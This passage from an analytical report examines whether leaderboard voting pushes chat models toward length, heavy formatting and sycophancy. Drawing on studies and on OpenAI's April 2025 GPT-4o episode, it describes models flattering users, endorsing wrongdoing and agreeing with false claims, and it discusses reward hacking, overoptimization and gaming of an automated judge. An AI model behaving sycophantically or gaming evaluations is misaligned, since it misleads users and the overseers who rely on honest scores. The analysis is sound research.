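About 500 pairs were enough to take the reward model from almost no preference for formatted answers to a strong one. Arena votes would probably have a weaker effect per battle, because Zhang and colleagues removed all the examples that could have taught the reward model not to favor formatting, while arena data contain many battles in which the formatted answer lost.

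They then tuned Llama 3 8B with DPO against several reward models. The tuned models all used more bold text and lists than the original, even the one whose reward model had seen no biased pairs. The effect was stronger when the chat model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score, which gave it more chances to produce formatting that scored well. After one round on 20,000 prompts, a model tuned this way was about as biased as one trained once on 60,000.

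A developer can train on biased comparisons without passing on most of the bias. Zhang and colleagues split the reward into two parts, one for quality and one for formatting, and used only the first. The reward model's preference for bold text fell from 89% to 54.5%, with no clear loss of accuracy on other tests. Deleting the affected comparisons instead removed 57% of the data and made the reward model worse.

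### Other possible causes

Preference tuning lengthened answers before the Arena existed. Singhal and colleagues cite studies from 2020 and 2021 that had already noticed it. Companies collect comparisons from their own raters too, and these people may have stronger tastes than arena voters. Findeis and colleagues measured which traits different groups preferred:

| The preferred answer | Arena voters | MultiPref raters | PRISM raters |
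|---|---|---|---|
| is longer | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| is more structured | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| has more bold and italics | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| is more enthusiastic | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| is friendlier | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

MultiPref's expert and non-expert raters are probably closer to a company's own annotators than arena voters are. They favoured length about twice as strongly as arena voters did. The scores understate the gap for bold text because they also depend on how often two answers differ. One answer had more bold and italics in 60% of the arena pairs and 31% of the MultiPref pairs. When the answers differed, the one with more won about 57% of the time on the Arena and 77% in MultiPref. The two groups judged different answers, so part of this gap may reflect the quality of the answers. Still, a developer that never used arena data could easily end up with a model that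 writes long, formatted answers.

AI judges are another likely cause, especially of emoji. When Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo pairs of answers that differed only in style, it chose the one with bold text 89.5% of the time and the one with emoji 87% of the time. They found no similar preference for emoji in arena votes, and the Arena's own estimate of their effect was close to zero. A company that replaces voters with an AI judge could therefore train its model to use more emoji than voters prefer.

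Models can also pick up a style from other models, since developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence against widespread copying of formatting. Among the commercial assistants, formatting alone was enough to identify which model had written an answer with 73% accuracy. ChatGPT tended to use headers and bold key points, while Claude tended to use plain lists. Accuracy was only 38.5% for models without chat training, so these habits come mostly from post-training. Two companies can still copy each other's tone while formatting their answers differently.

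Reasoning training seems to have had little effect on the length of answers to simple questions. In the test by Borisov and colleagues, GPT-5.2 wrote 87 unnecessary characters without its reasoning mode and 90 with it. These counts exclude the reasoning itself wherever the company reported it separately. Reasoning could have a larger effect on difficult questions, where the model has more to explain.

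Companies also learn from their own users, as OpenAI did when it brought GPT-4o back. Such feedback can make a model warmer or less warm without involving the Arena. Some users find structured answers easier to read, and for them a developer that adds headings is improving the product. In 2025, LMArena described its style coefficients as fairly stable over time, so voters' taste for style does not seem to have grown.

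### Telling the causes apart

The Arena made style control the default in May 2025, so models should now gain much less rank from length and formatting. If developers had been adding these to climb the leaderboard, answers should have stopped getting longer and more heavily formatted within a few model generations. The change should have affected tone less, because the standard adjustment does not cover it.

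The models that Findeis and colleagues tested don't follow this pattern. Claude's use of bold text kept rising after May 2025, and GPT-5-Chat, released that August, used more bold text than GPT-4o. OpenAI then cut length and formatting sharply, which fits the leaderboard explanation, but it also cut warmth. Google kept nearly all of Gemini's bold text and dropped most of its enthusiasm, the opposite of what the new rule would encourage. Results from so few models can't rule out an effect at one company, but the leaderboard seems unlikely to have been the main influence on all three companies.

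Researchers could examine this more closely using the Arena's release of 140,000 battles, which covers the weeks before and after the change. That period is long enough to see whether voters behaved differently, but too short for most developers to train and release new models in response.

Style control also leaves the votes unchanged. A developer that trains a reward model on the raw votes will still teach it that long answers tend to win, even if length no longer helps on the leaderboard. To isolate the effect of arena votes, researchers could tune three copies of one chat model on the same prompts and pairs of answers, with the winners chosen by arena voters for one copy, a company's raters for another and an AI judge for the third. They could then compare the length, formatting and tone of the copies' answers to new prompts. If the copy trained on arena votes drifted no further than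 the others, the Arena would be only one of several sources of the same preferences.

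## Whether competition for votes makes assistants flatter their users

Extra length and bold text mostly waste readers' time, but flattery can change the advice they get. Suppose a tenant has stopped paying rent because the heating is broken, and asks a chatbot whether that was reasonable. If a sycophantic model praises the tenant for standing firm and leaves out the risk of eviction, the tenant may well vote for that answer.

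People who blame the Arena for assistants' flattery argue that voters favour agreement and praise, that developers train on votes or similar feedback, and that competition for rank pushes every developer towards flattery. Each claim needs its own evidence, because voters could favour agreement without any developer training on their votes, and a model could learn to flatter from data unrelated to a leaderboard.

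Agreeing with users is often correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim, preference or view of themselves calls for correction or doubt. A study that counts all agreement as sycophantic will overstate how often assistants flatter their users.

### What people prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) studied 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset where crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 marked how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. The researchers fitted a formula much like the Arena's style adjustment, with one coefficient per feature. It predicted 71.3% of choices in new comparisons, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained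 on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the features that most increased an answer's chance of winning, though not always the strongest. Truthful answers also won more often, all else equal. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare two kinds of answers about 266 common misconceptions, one arguing persuasively for the misconception and the other explaining why it was wrong. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up. This suggests that people can choose a sycophantic answer because it misleads them, even if it doesn't flatter them.

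Assistants have more opportunity to flatter users who ask about their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice, counting only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected what the user had done or planned to do. On general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

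The best-known result of this work is that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do. That figure covers the advice questions and the Reddit posts together (Stanford, 2026). It appears to be an average gap in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. People who talked to the endorsing version were afterward about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the three experiments, participants rated the quality of endorsing answers 9–15% higher. They also trusted the endorsing model more and said they were more likely to use it again.

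Each participant in those experiments saw only one version, so nobody chose between two answers as an arena voter does. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a study that is closer to a vote, in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic system was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

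Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no preference for more flattery. Their 1,500 participants did tasks such as investing money, choosing how much to give to a stranger and predicting what a stock would do. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and others to the same chatbot with instructions to be more sycophantic. About 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

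Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, though that difference could be due to chance. On the same question, they clearly preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, by 5.6 points.

These results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral version, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a model about as sycophantic as its competitors with a much more sycophantic one. People may like validation up to a point that current models have already reached, which is how Conlon and Schwardmann interpret their own data. If so, a developer gains votes by validating users moderately but not by going further. The subject may matter too, since most people care more about being right in a family quarrel than in a stock forecast.

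### What arena voters prefer

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta looked for the same preference in arena votes. They collected comparisons in which the user made at least one claim. An AI grader judged whether each claim was valid and scored each answer's agreement from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The grader agreed with human reviewers about 92% of the time. For comparison, they also used the grader on the Anthropic data and on Community Alignment, a collection of judgments from people in five countries, designed to capture diverse values.

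| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

More than half of the arena comparisons had equally agreeable answers. When the answers differed, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time (28.4 out of 48.2). The figure for the Anthropic data is also 59%, so on this measure arena voters seem to favor agreeable answers no more than crowdworkers do. In Community Alignment it is 52%.

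Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Their Arena figures only partly support this. When users made valid factual claims, voters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 14.2 percentage points. But the largest gap they list for the Arena, 23.4 points, is for moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. For those claims, the gap was 3.4 points in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena voters also favoured agreement about twice as strongly when the stakes were high.

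The 23.4-point gap may be imprecise. The researchers listed any category with more than 100 comparisons, and with only about 100, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. Refusals could also explain part of the gap, because an answer that challenges an immoral claim may decline to help, and Movva and colleagues found that Arena voters strongly dislike refusals. Still, people who ask the Arena to take their side in a dispute seem to reward answers that do.

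Warmth makes flattery harder to measure. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets, including one from LMSYS. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. A vote for a validating answer can reward tact rather than flattery because, as *FIGS* (2026) points out, the validation measure also flags replies that acknowledge someone's feelings and then correctly disagree.

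### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update is the best-documented case of user feedback helping to make a popular assistant flatter people.

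OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including ones for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and brought in newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes looked beneficial separately but together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

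An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while user feedback scores them 0.4 and 0.7. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.94 to 0.79. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

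The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none specifically flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company chose the users' approval over the testers' doubts and launched the update. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

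OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. User feedback may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying the standing instructions at launch had "unintended behavior effects".

OpenAI does not blame arena votes in either of its accounts. A user who gives a thumbs-up rates one answer on its own, while an arena voter compares two and may notice flattery more easily when the other answer is plain. But the update passed a test with ordinary users, in which OpenAI could look at side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs ratings and usage. If those users did not object to the flattery, arena voters might not have objected either.

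OpenAI also seems to have had a much larger source of comparisons than the Arena. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". At two million choices a day, OpenAI would need about six weeks to match the Arena's 82 million votes. A company with this much feedback could train a flattering model without looking at a leaderboard.

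### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference tuning makes a model agree more with false beliefs. They start from the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(k × reward) / Z

Here k measures how hard training pushes toward high rewards, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that all answers agreeing with the user's mistake earn the same reward, and that all corrections earn a reward that is lower by d. Then

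new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(k × d)

The arena data allow a rough estimate of d. A reward model that had learned only that the more agreeable answer wins 59% of the time would give agreement a bonus of ln(0.59/0.41), or 0.36. If the original model agreed with a false claim 20% of the time, that rate would rise to 26% at k = 1 and 51% at k = 4. A preference that decides relatively few votes could therefore more than double how often a model agrees with false claims. This example assumes that voters favour false agreement as much as agreement in general, which the data do not establish for factual mistakes.

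For weak training, the chance of agreeing changes by approximately k × p × (1 − p) × d, where p is the original chance. The factor p × (1 − p) is almost zero when the model is nearly certain to correct the user. A model that agrees 1% of the time would still agree only about 4% of the time at k = 4. It is therefore much harder for preference tuning to make a model agree with a mistake that it firmly rejected beforehand.

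Corrections may earn higher rewards on average, but if a few agreeing answers earn exceptionally high rewards, strong training will make those answers dominate. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards commonly differed between agreeing and correcting answers, and that these differences changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop preference tuning from increasing sycophancy.

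Real training has had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from the training of Claude 2, an Anthropic chat model from 2023, to pick the best of up to 32 answers. This reduced how often answers changed to suit the user's opinion or repeated the user's mistakes. But during its actual reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to slant its feedback to please them.

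A developer can also introduce sycophancy through an AI judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for desirable values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Under the rules for social harmony, the judge should reward avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B on 30,823 prompts from the Arena and the Anthropic data, using rewards from an AI judge.

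For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of the model to show the value and another to show its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained for the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, and the copies trained for the opposites did so 36.9% of the time. After ten steps, the gap was only 0.3 points. The researchers had picked values likely to produce sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment used arena prompts but not arena votes, so it shows that a developer who avoids human votes can still reward flattery by accident.

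### Flattery before preference tuning

A model may be sycophantic before it learns from any votes. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. They used separate tests of whether a model drops a correct answer under pressure, echoes the user's opinions, or protects the user's self-image in personal advice. These are the sycophancy rates on the last two:

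| Test and model | Text prediction only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Personal advice, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Personal advice, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
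| Personal advice, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the increase in sycophancy came when the models learned to imitate good answers. Across all three tests, preference tuning raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3's score for echoing opinions, which rose by nearly 12 points during the final training stage. That stage rewarded answers a program could verify, so a human preference for flattery can't directly explain the increase.

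This is strong evidence against blaming preference tuning alone, but it doesn't rule out an effect from votes. If votes or thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had already made a larger model agreeable, a smaller one fine-tuned on its answers could become agreeable too. The three models are also small, and their developers were not trying to keep hundreds of millions of users happy. OpenAI's experience shows that preference signals can do much more damage when a company gives them too much weight.

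### Who blames the leaderboard

Surge AI makes the most direct accusation, in a post launching its own leaderboard, Antidote. The company argues that arena voters decide in about two seconds, and that developers have learned to win them over with length, formatting, emoji and flattery. In one example, a user asks how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. An answer that called this "a thrilling challenge" and supplied a plan beat one that said it was impossible.

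Surge sells expert ratings, and Antidote competes with the Arena, so Surge profits if developers lose faith in public votes. That is a good reason to ask how Surge chose its examples, though it doesn't make them false. In an earlier post, Surge said it disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it examined, but it did not explain how it selected the votes or treated ties. Someone who flipped a coin would disagree with about half of the votes that named a winner, so the figure implies that votes carry almost no information about quality, whereas LMSYS found good agreement between voters and experts. The two mistaken votes that Surge describes in that post, about a film quotation and the size of a cake pan, involve factual errors rather than flattery.

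Surge's most serious claim, which it attributes to the Wall Street Journal, is that OpenAI's pursuit of arena rank was a major cause of the GPT-4o episode. Surge also quotes an internal memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". The memo is good evidence that Altman cared about the ranking. But judging by the extract in Low (2025), it appears to come from the company's "code red" over competition from Google, which the newspaper covered in December 2025. If so, Altman wrote it months after the rollback, and it cannot show what motivated the April update.

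Other critics object more broadly to the leaderboard's incentives. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* argues that it encourages companies to build models that score well rather than ones that are better and safer for users. Turing Post treated the GPT-4o update and *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which made news in the same week, as two examples of bad metrics distorting AI. The comparison is reasonable, but it does not connect the update to the Arena. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Surge also quotes, complained that some teams were getting "better LM Arena models" instead of better models overall. He suspected that lists, bullet points and emoji characterized those models, and did not mention flattery.

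404 Media reported that the Arena responded to *The Leaderboard Illusion* by saying it had helped Meta with testing before release, as it had helped many other companies, and that its tools and much of its data were open. Angelopoulos also defended the testing practices in an interview, Web Directions' *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*. These replies address charges of unfairness, but not the charge that the Arena encourages flattery. The Arena's most relevant work on flattery is its 2025 analysis of tone, but its standard style adjustment still leaves tone out.

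The enthusiastic experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and the more sycophantic Grok 4.1 fit the critics' account, but Google's models fit it less well. Gemini 3 Pro lacked the frequent compliments that Findeis and colleagues had measured in Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet Gemini 3 "blew past" OpenAI on a leaderboard of model performance, according to a newspaper report that Low reproduces.

If competition were steadily increasing flattery, newer models should be more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, in addition to the two models in their experiment. Every model gave more arguments for the side the user leaned toward than against it. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. Measures of agreement and praise showed no significant trend either.

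A flat trend is still consistent with competition having raised sycophancy to its present level and now keeping it there. An average across 17 companies also doesn't show what the leaders did in a particular month. Researchers could learn more by comparing each model's sycophancy with its Arena score while controlling for general ability. They could also compare the private variants a company rejected with the one it released, but only the companies and the Arena have those data.

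Developers also compete for customers who don't follow the ranking, including businesses that want reliable code and have little use for a model that praises faulty work. Goedecke, in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, notes that public opinion about the strongest models had differed from the leaderboard for at least a year, citing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models as an example. According to the newspaper report that Low reproduces, Anthropic had moved slightly ahead of OpenAI among corporate clients.

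### One vote and months of use

An Arena voter usually judges a single exchange, before acting on the advice. A flattering answer can win even if the user later regrets following it, which the Arena never records. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its sycophantic GPT-4o update and said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Long-term use creates its own pressure to flatter, however, because people often return to a product that is pleasant, and a company earns more when they do. Cheng and colleagues found that participants wanted to return to the model that had made them less willing to apologize. They asked immediately after one conversation, so the answers don't show how people would feel after months. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports gradual harm to users' relationships with other people. Someone who finds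 friends more tiring may not blame the chatbot, and may use it more.

A regular assistant also knows more about the user than an anonymous arena model does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph describing the user just before a message designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Describing a different person had little effect. Arena votes on anonymous models give little information about this kind of flattery, because it depends on what an assistant has learned about its user.

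Experience with AI may also protect people from flattery. In the study by Conlon and Schwardmann, the ordinary chatbot favoured each participant's first leaning, but talking to it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. The effect was larger among people who used AI at least weekly, perhaps because they had learned to discount its support. The more sycophantic version had no clear effect on the gap between people with opposite leanings, so the extra flattery removed most of the benefit of asking for advice.

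## What happens to a ranking when models are trained on its votes

Developers who train their models on arena votes can change the ranking. The order would stay the same if every model gained the same number of points, but the ranking becomes misleading when some developers fit their models to voters' habits more closely than others do.

### Quality and taste

Suppose that a model's Arena score is the sum of two parts:

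score = q + t

Here q is the part that comes from giving better answers, and t is the part that comes from appealing to arena voters' tastes in ways that don't improve the answers, such as padding or praise. The two are hard to separate, since a clear layout can be both attractive and useful.

Training on votes tends to raise both parts, because a vote doesn't show why the voter preferred an answer. Take three invented models that start with no points from taste:

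| Model | Score before training | Gain in quality | Gain from taste | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 10 | 5 | 1,515 |
| B | 1,480 | 10 | 30 | 1,520 |
| C | 1,460 | 10 | 60 | 1,530 |

Every model has improved, but the order has reversed. C should now win 52% of its battles with A, though on quality alone it would win only 44%. If all three had gained 30 points from taste, the order would still be correct.

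How far readers can trust a lead therefore depends on how much t varies between models, compared with q. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive a formula for a measure that equals the truth plus random noise. Applied to the ranking, with t as the noise, it gives

expected lead in quality = lead in score × Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(t))

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the models' quality has a standard deviation of 30 points. If taste has a standard deviation of 10 points, a 20-point lead in score means an expected lead of 18 points in quality. That expected lead falls to 10 points if the standard deviation of taste is 30, and to 4 points if it is 60.

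The formula assumes that q and t follow bell curves and are unrelated, but in the table the weakest model gained the most from taste, so a higher score went with lower quality. A developer that can't match its rivals' quality has an obvious reason to cater to voters' taste, but so do the leaders, because they are often only a few points apart. Style control removes some of t, but leaves the points a model earns through tone.

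### Pushing a reward model too far

In the example, training never made a model worse, but real training can. This happens through overoptimization, when a developer trains a model too hard to score well on a reward model.

To study it, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of true quality that they could apply to huge numbers of answers. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, then optimized a chat model against the smaller models. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the scores from the large one rose at first and then fell.

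One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the chat model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger n produces answers that are less typical of the original model. Gao and colleagues measured this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and used its square root, d:

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

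Picking the best of 16 answers gives d = 1.35, and picking the best of 1,000 gives 2.43. The true reward, as scored by the large model, followed the curve

true reward = d(α − βd)

The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how soon the small reward model's errors outweigh the gains. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 at d = 5. At d = 10 it is back to zero, so the answers are no better than before optimization.

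These values only illustrate the shape. Reaching d = 5 would require picking the best of about 200 billion answers, but the experiments stopped at 60,000, where d is 3.16. Smaller reward models have a larger β, so the peak comes at a smaller d. Reinforcement learning, the other method, moves the chat model much further from its starting point and follows a different curve, d(α − β ln d).

The decline probably happens because a reward model learns from ordinary answers and then has to score unusual ones. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted preferences little better than chance.

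The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a result that true quality inevitably rises and then declines for a broad class of methods like best-of-n.

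Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the attainable gain depends on the amount of data:

largest gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of ln M and d²)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once d² exceeds ln M, further optimization brings no more true reward and risks overoptimization. They tested the dependence on M with up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to arena prompts, again using a large reward model in place of people. The formula fitted well, even when random noise reversed a third of the verdicts. They have not yet tested it with human votes or by training a chat model.

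If the formula holds for arena votes, using all 82 million votes instead of the roughly 334,000 public battles would raise the largest possible gain by only about 20%, so a large private collection is less of an advantage than its size suggests. The increase would be greater if what a model learns from one prompt carried over poorly to others.

These experiments measure how a reward model departs from the judgments it was trained to predict. On the Arena, a developer that overoptimizes against a reward model will lose battles, because the model scores its answers more highly than people do. The developer can privately enter several versions, see which one voters like best and stop there. That version has the highest q + t but may not have the highest q. Gao and colleagues warn that their set-up leaves out this second gap, between the judgments people give and what they really want.

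### Choosing among private variants

A developer that releases the best of many private variants gains partly by luck. The Arena put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure, since a score typically differs from its true value by about 5 points after 3,000 votes, and the highest of 50 such errors averages about 2.25 times that, or 11 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) independently estimates a gain of about 10 points from picking the best of 27 variants after 3,464 votes.

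Luck affects scores more when there are fewer votes. Singh and colleagues' own variants had scores with margins of error of roughly 20 points either way, about twice as wide as in this calculation. With such margins, the best-scoring of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high until new votes corrected it.

Singh and colleagues suggested much larger gains. The body of their paper reports that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points in a simulation, while a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, the Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the width of the bell curve from which the simulation drew the variants' scores. That width determines the result, so the simulation can't show how much a real developer would gain.

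The note also points out that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, which can be large. Singh and colleagues entered two variants of Cohere's Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models in between. Luck may explain some of the 38-point gap, but probably not all of it.

Testing more variants inflates the best score further, but each extra variant adds less. In a simulated benchmark in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), the best of 3 variants scored 1.5 percentage points too high and the best of 50 scored 4.0 points too high. Some bias remains even if nobody tests privately because, as *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains, sorting any set of models by score pushes lucky ones towards the top.

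On a fixed benchmark, variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, which limits how much a developer gains by trying many. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that a lead found by testing 27 related variants needs the same margin as one found by testing 5 to 19 independent ones. Similarity between variants limits the gain less on the Arena, where each variant is judged on different prompts by different voters, so even identical copies can get different scores.

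New votes remove luck but not a real advantage in taste. Suppose a developer has 27 variants of one model that differ mainly in tone, with a standard deviation of 5 points in quality and 15 in taste. The variant with the highest true score will be about 32 points above the average, and by the formula for quality and taste, about 28 of those points come from taste. If the variants differed mainly in coding ability, most of the gain would come from quality, but outsiders rarely know how a developer's variants differ.

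### AutoEval

On 30 July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the company launched AutoEval, which ranks models with a reward model in place of voters. It can rank a new model in under an hour, while human votes take days to collect. Arena trained the text version on millions of votes and uses it as follows:

1. Arena samples real prompts and answers from live battles.
2. The new model answers the same prompts, and its answers replace one side of each battle.
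3. The reward model scores both answers, and Arena converts the difference into a probability. If the new model has a 70% chance of winning, it gets 0.7 of a vote.
4. Arena combines these partial votes with human votes on other models and calculates a score in the usual way.

The leaderboard marks the result as an AutoEval score until enough people have voted.

To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data through April 2026 and used it to rank models released later. The AutoEval ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. AutoEval identified the better of two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart.

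A high correlation is easier to reach when the models differ widely in ability, and Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval had already reached about 0.98. The pairwise comparisons are more impressive because 10 points is a small gap. But both results measure agreement with voters, so AutoEval may reproduce their taste as well as their judgment of quality.

The correlation also depends on which models are tested. Suppose the live scores have a standard deviation of 40 points and AutoEval's errors have a standard deviation of 5. If the errors are unrelated to the live scores, the correlation is 0.99. Now suppose some developers train against a similar reward model, and their models gain many points on AutoEval that they don't gain with human voters. If this raises the standard deviation of the errors to 25, the correlation falls to 0.85, even though AutoEval's reward model hasn't changed.

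A developer could do this without Arena's own reward model by training a substitute on the public votes. The substitute would probably share many of the same errors. Some models in Arena's test may have gone through such training, so the result is some evidence that AutoEval works on models with ordinary preference tuning. The test doesn't show how well AutoEval would work if developers deliberately aimed at its scores. In the tuning experiment by Frick and colleagues, the reward model that best reproduced the voters' ranking failed to improve a chat model trained against it.

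Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist candidates from a large pool. A developer that did so could test many more variants than with human voters, and each test would be another chance to pick one that the reward model overrates. Messing estimates that picking the best of 27 variants adds about 41 points when a single automatic judge decides, four times as much as with human voters. Extra battles don't remove an automatic judge's biases, because the same judge decides every battle. Arena's reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose chat models do, so its bias may be smaller.

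If a model scores well with the reward model but not with people, live votes should eventually show it. Its AutoEval score could still be too high in the days after launch, when a new model gets the most attention. Arena could measure this risk by tuning several copies of a model against a reward model built from public votes, each more heavily than the last, and checking at what point their AutoEval scores begin to diverge from human votes.

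### Ten models trained on their own votes

*RSI Arena* shows the full loop on a small scale, with earlier votes informing later training. After the first round of voting, each of the ten AI agents received data from its own model's 213 to 276 battles, including both answers and the votes. The agent then had three days to improve the model before a second round.

By their own accounts, nine of the ten trained on this material. Four used the preferred and rejected answers as pairs, and four used the preferred answers to build examples for the model to imitate. GPT-6 Astra wrote 76 corrected answers. MiniMax M3.1 Flash instead trained its model on the model's own answers to public prompts.

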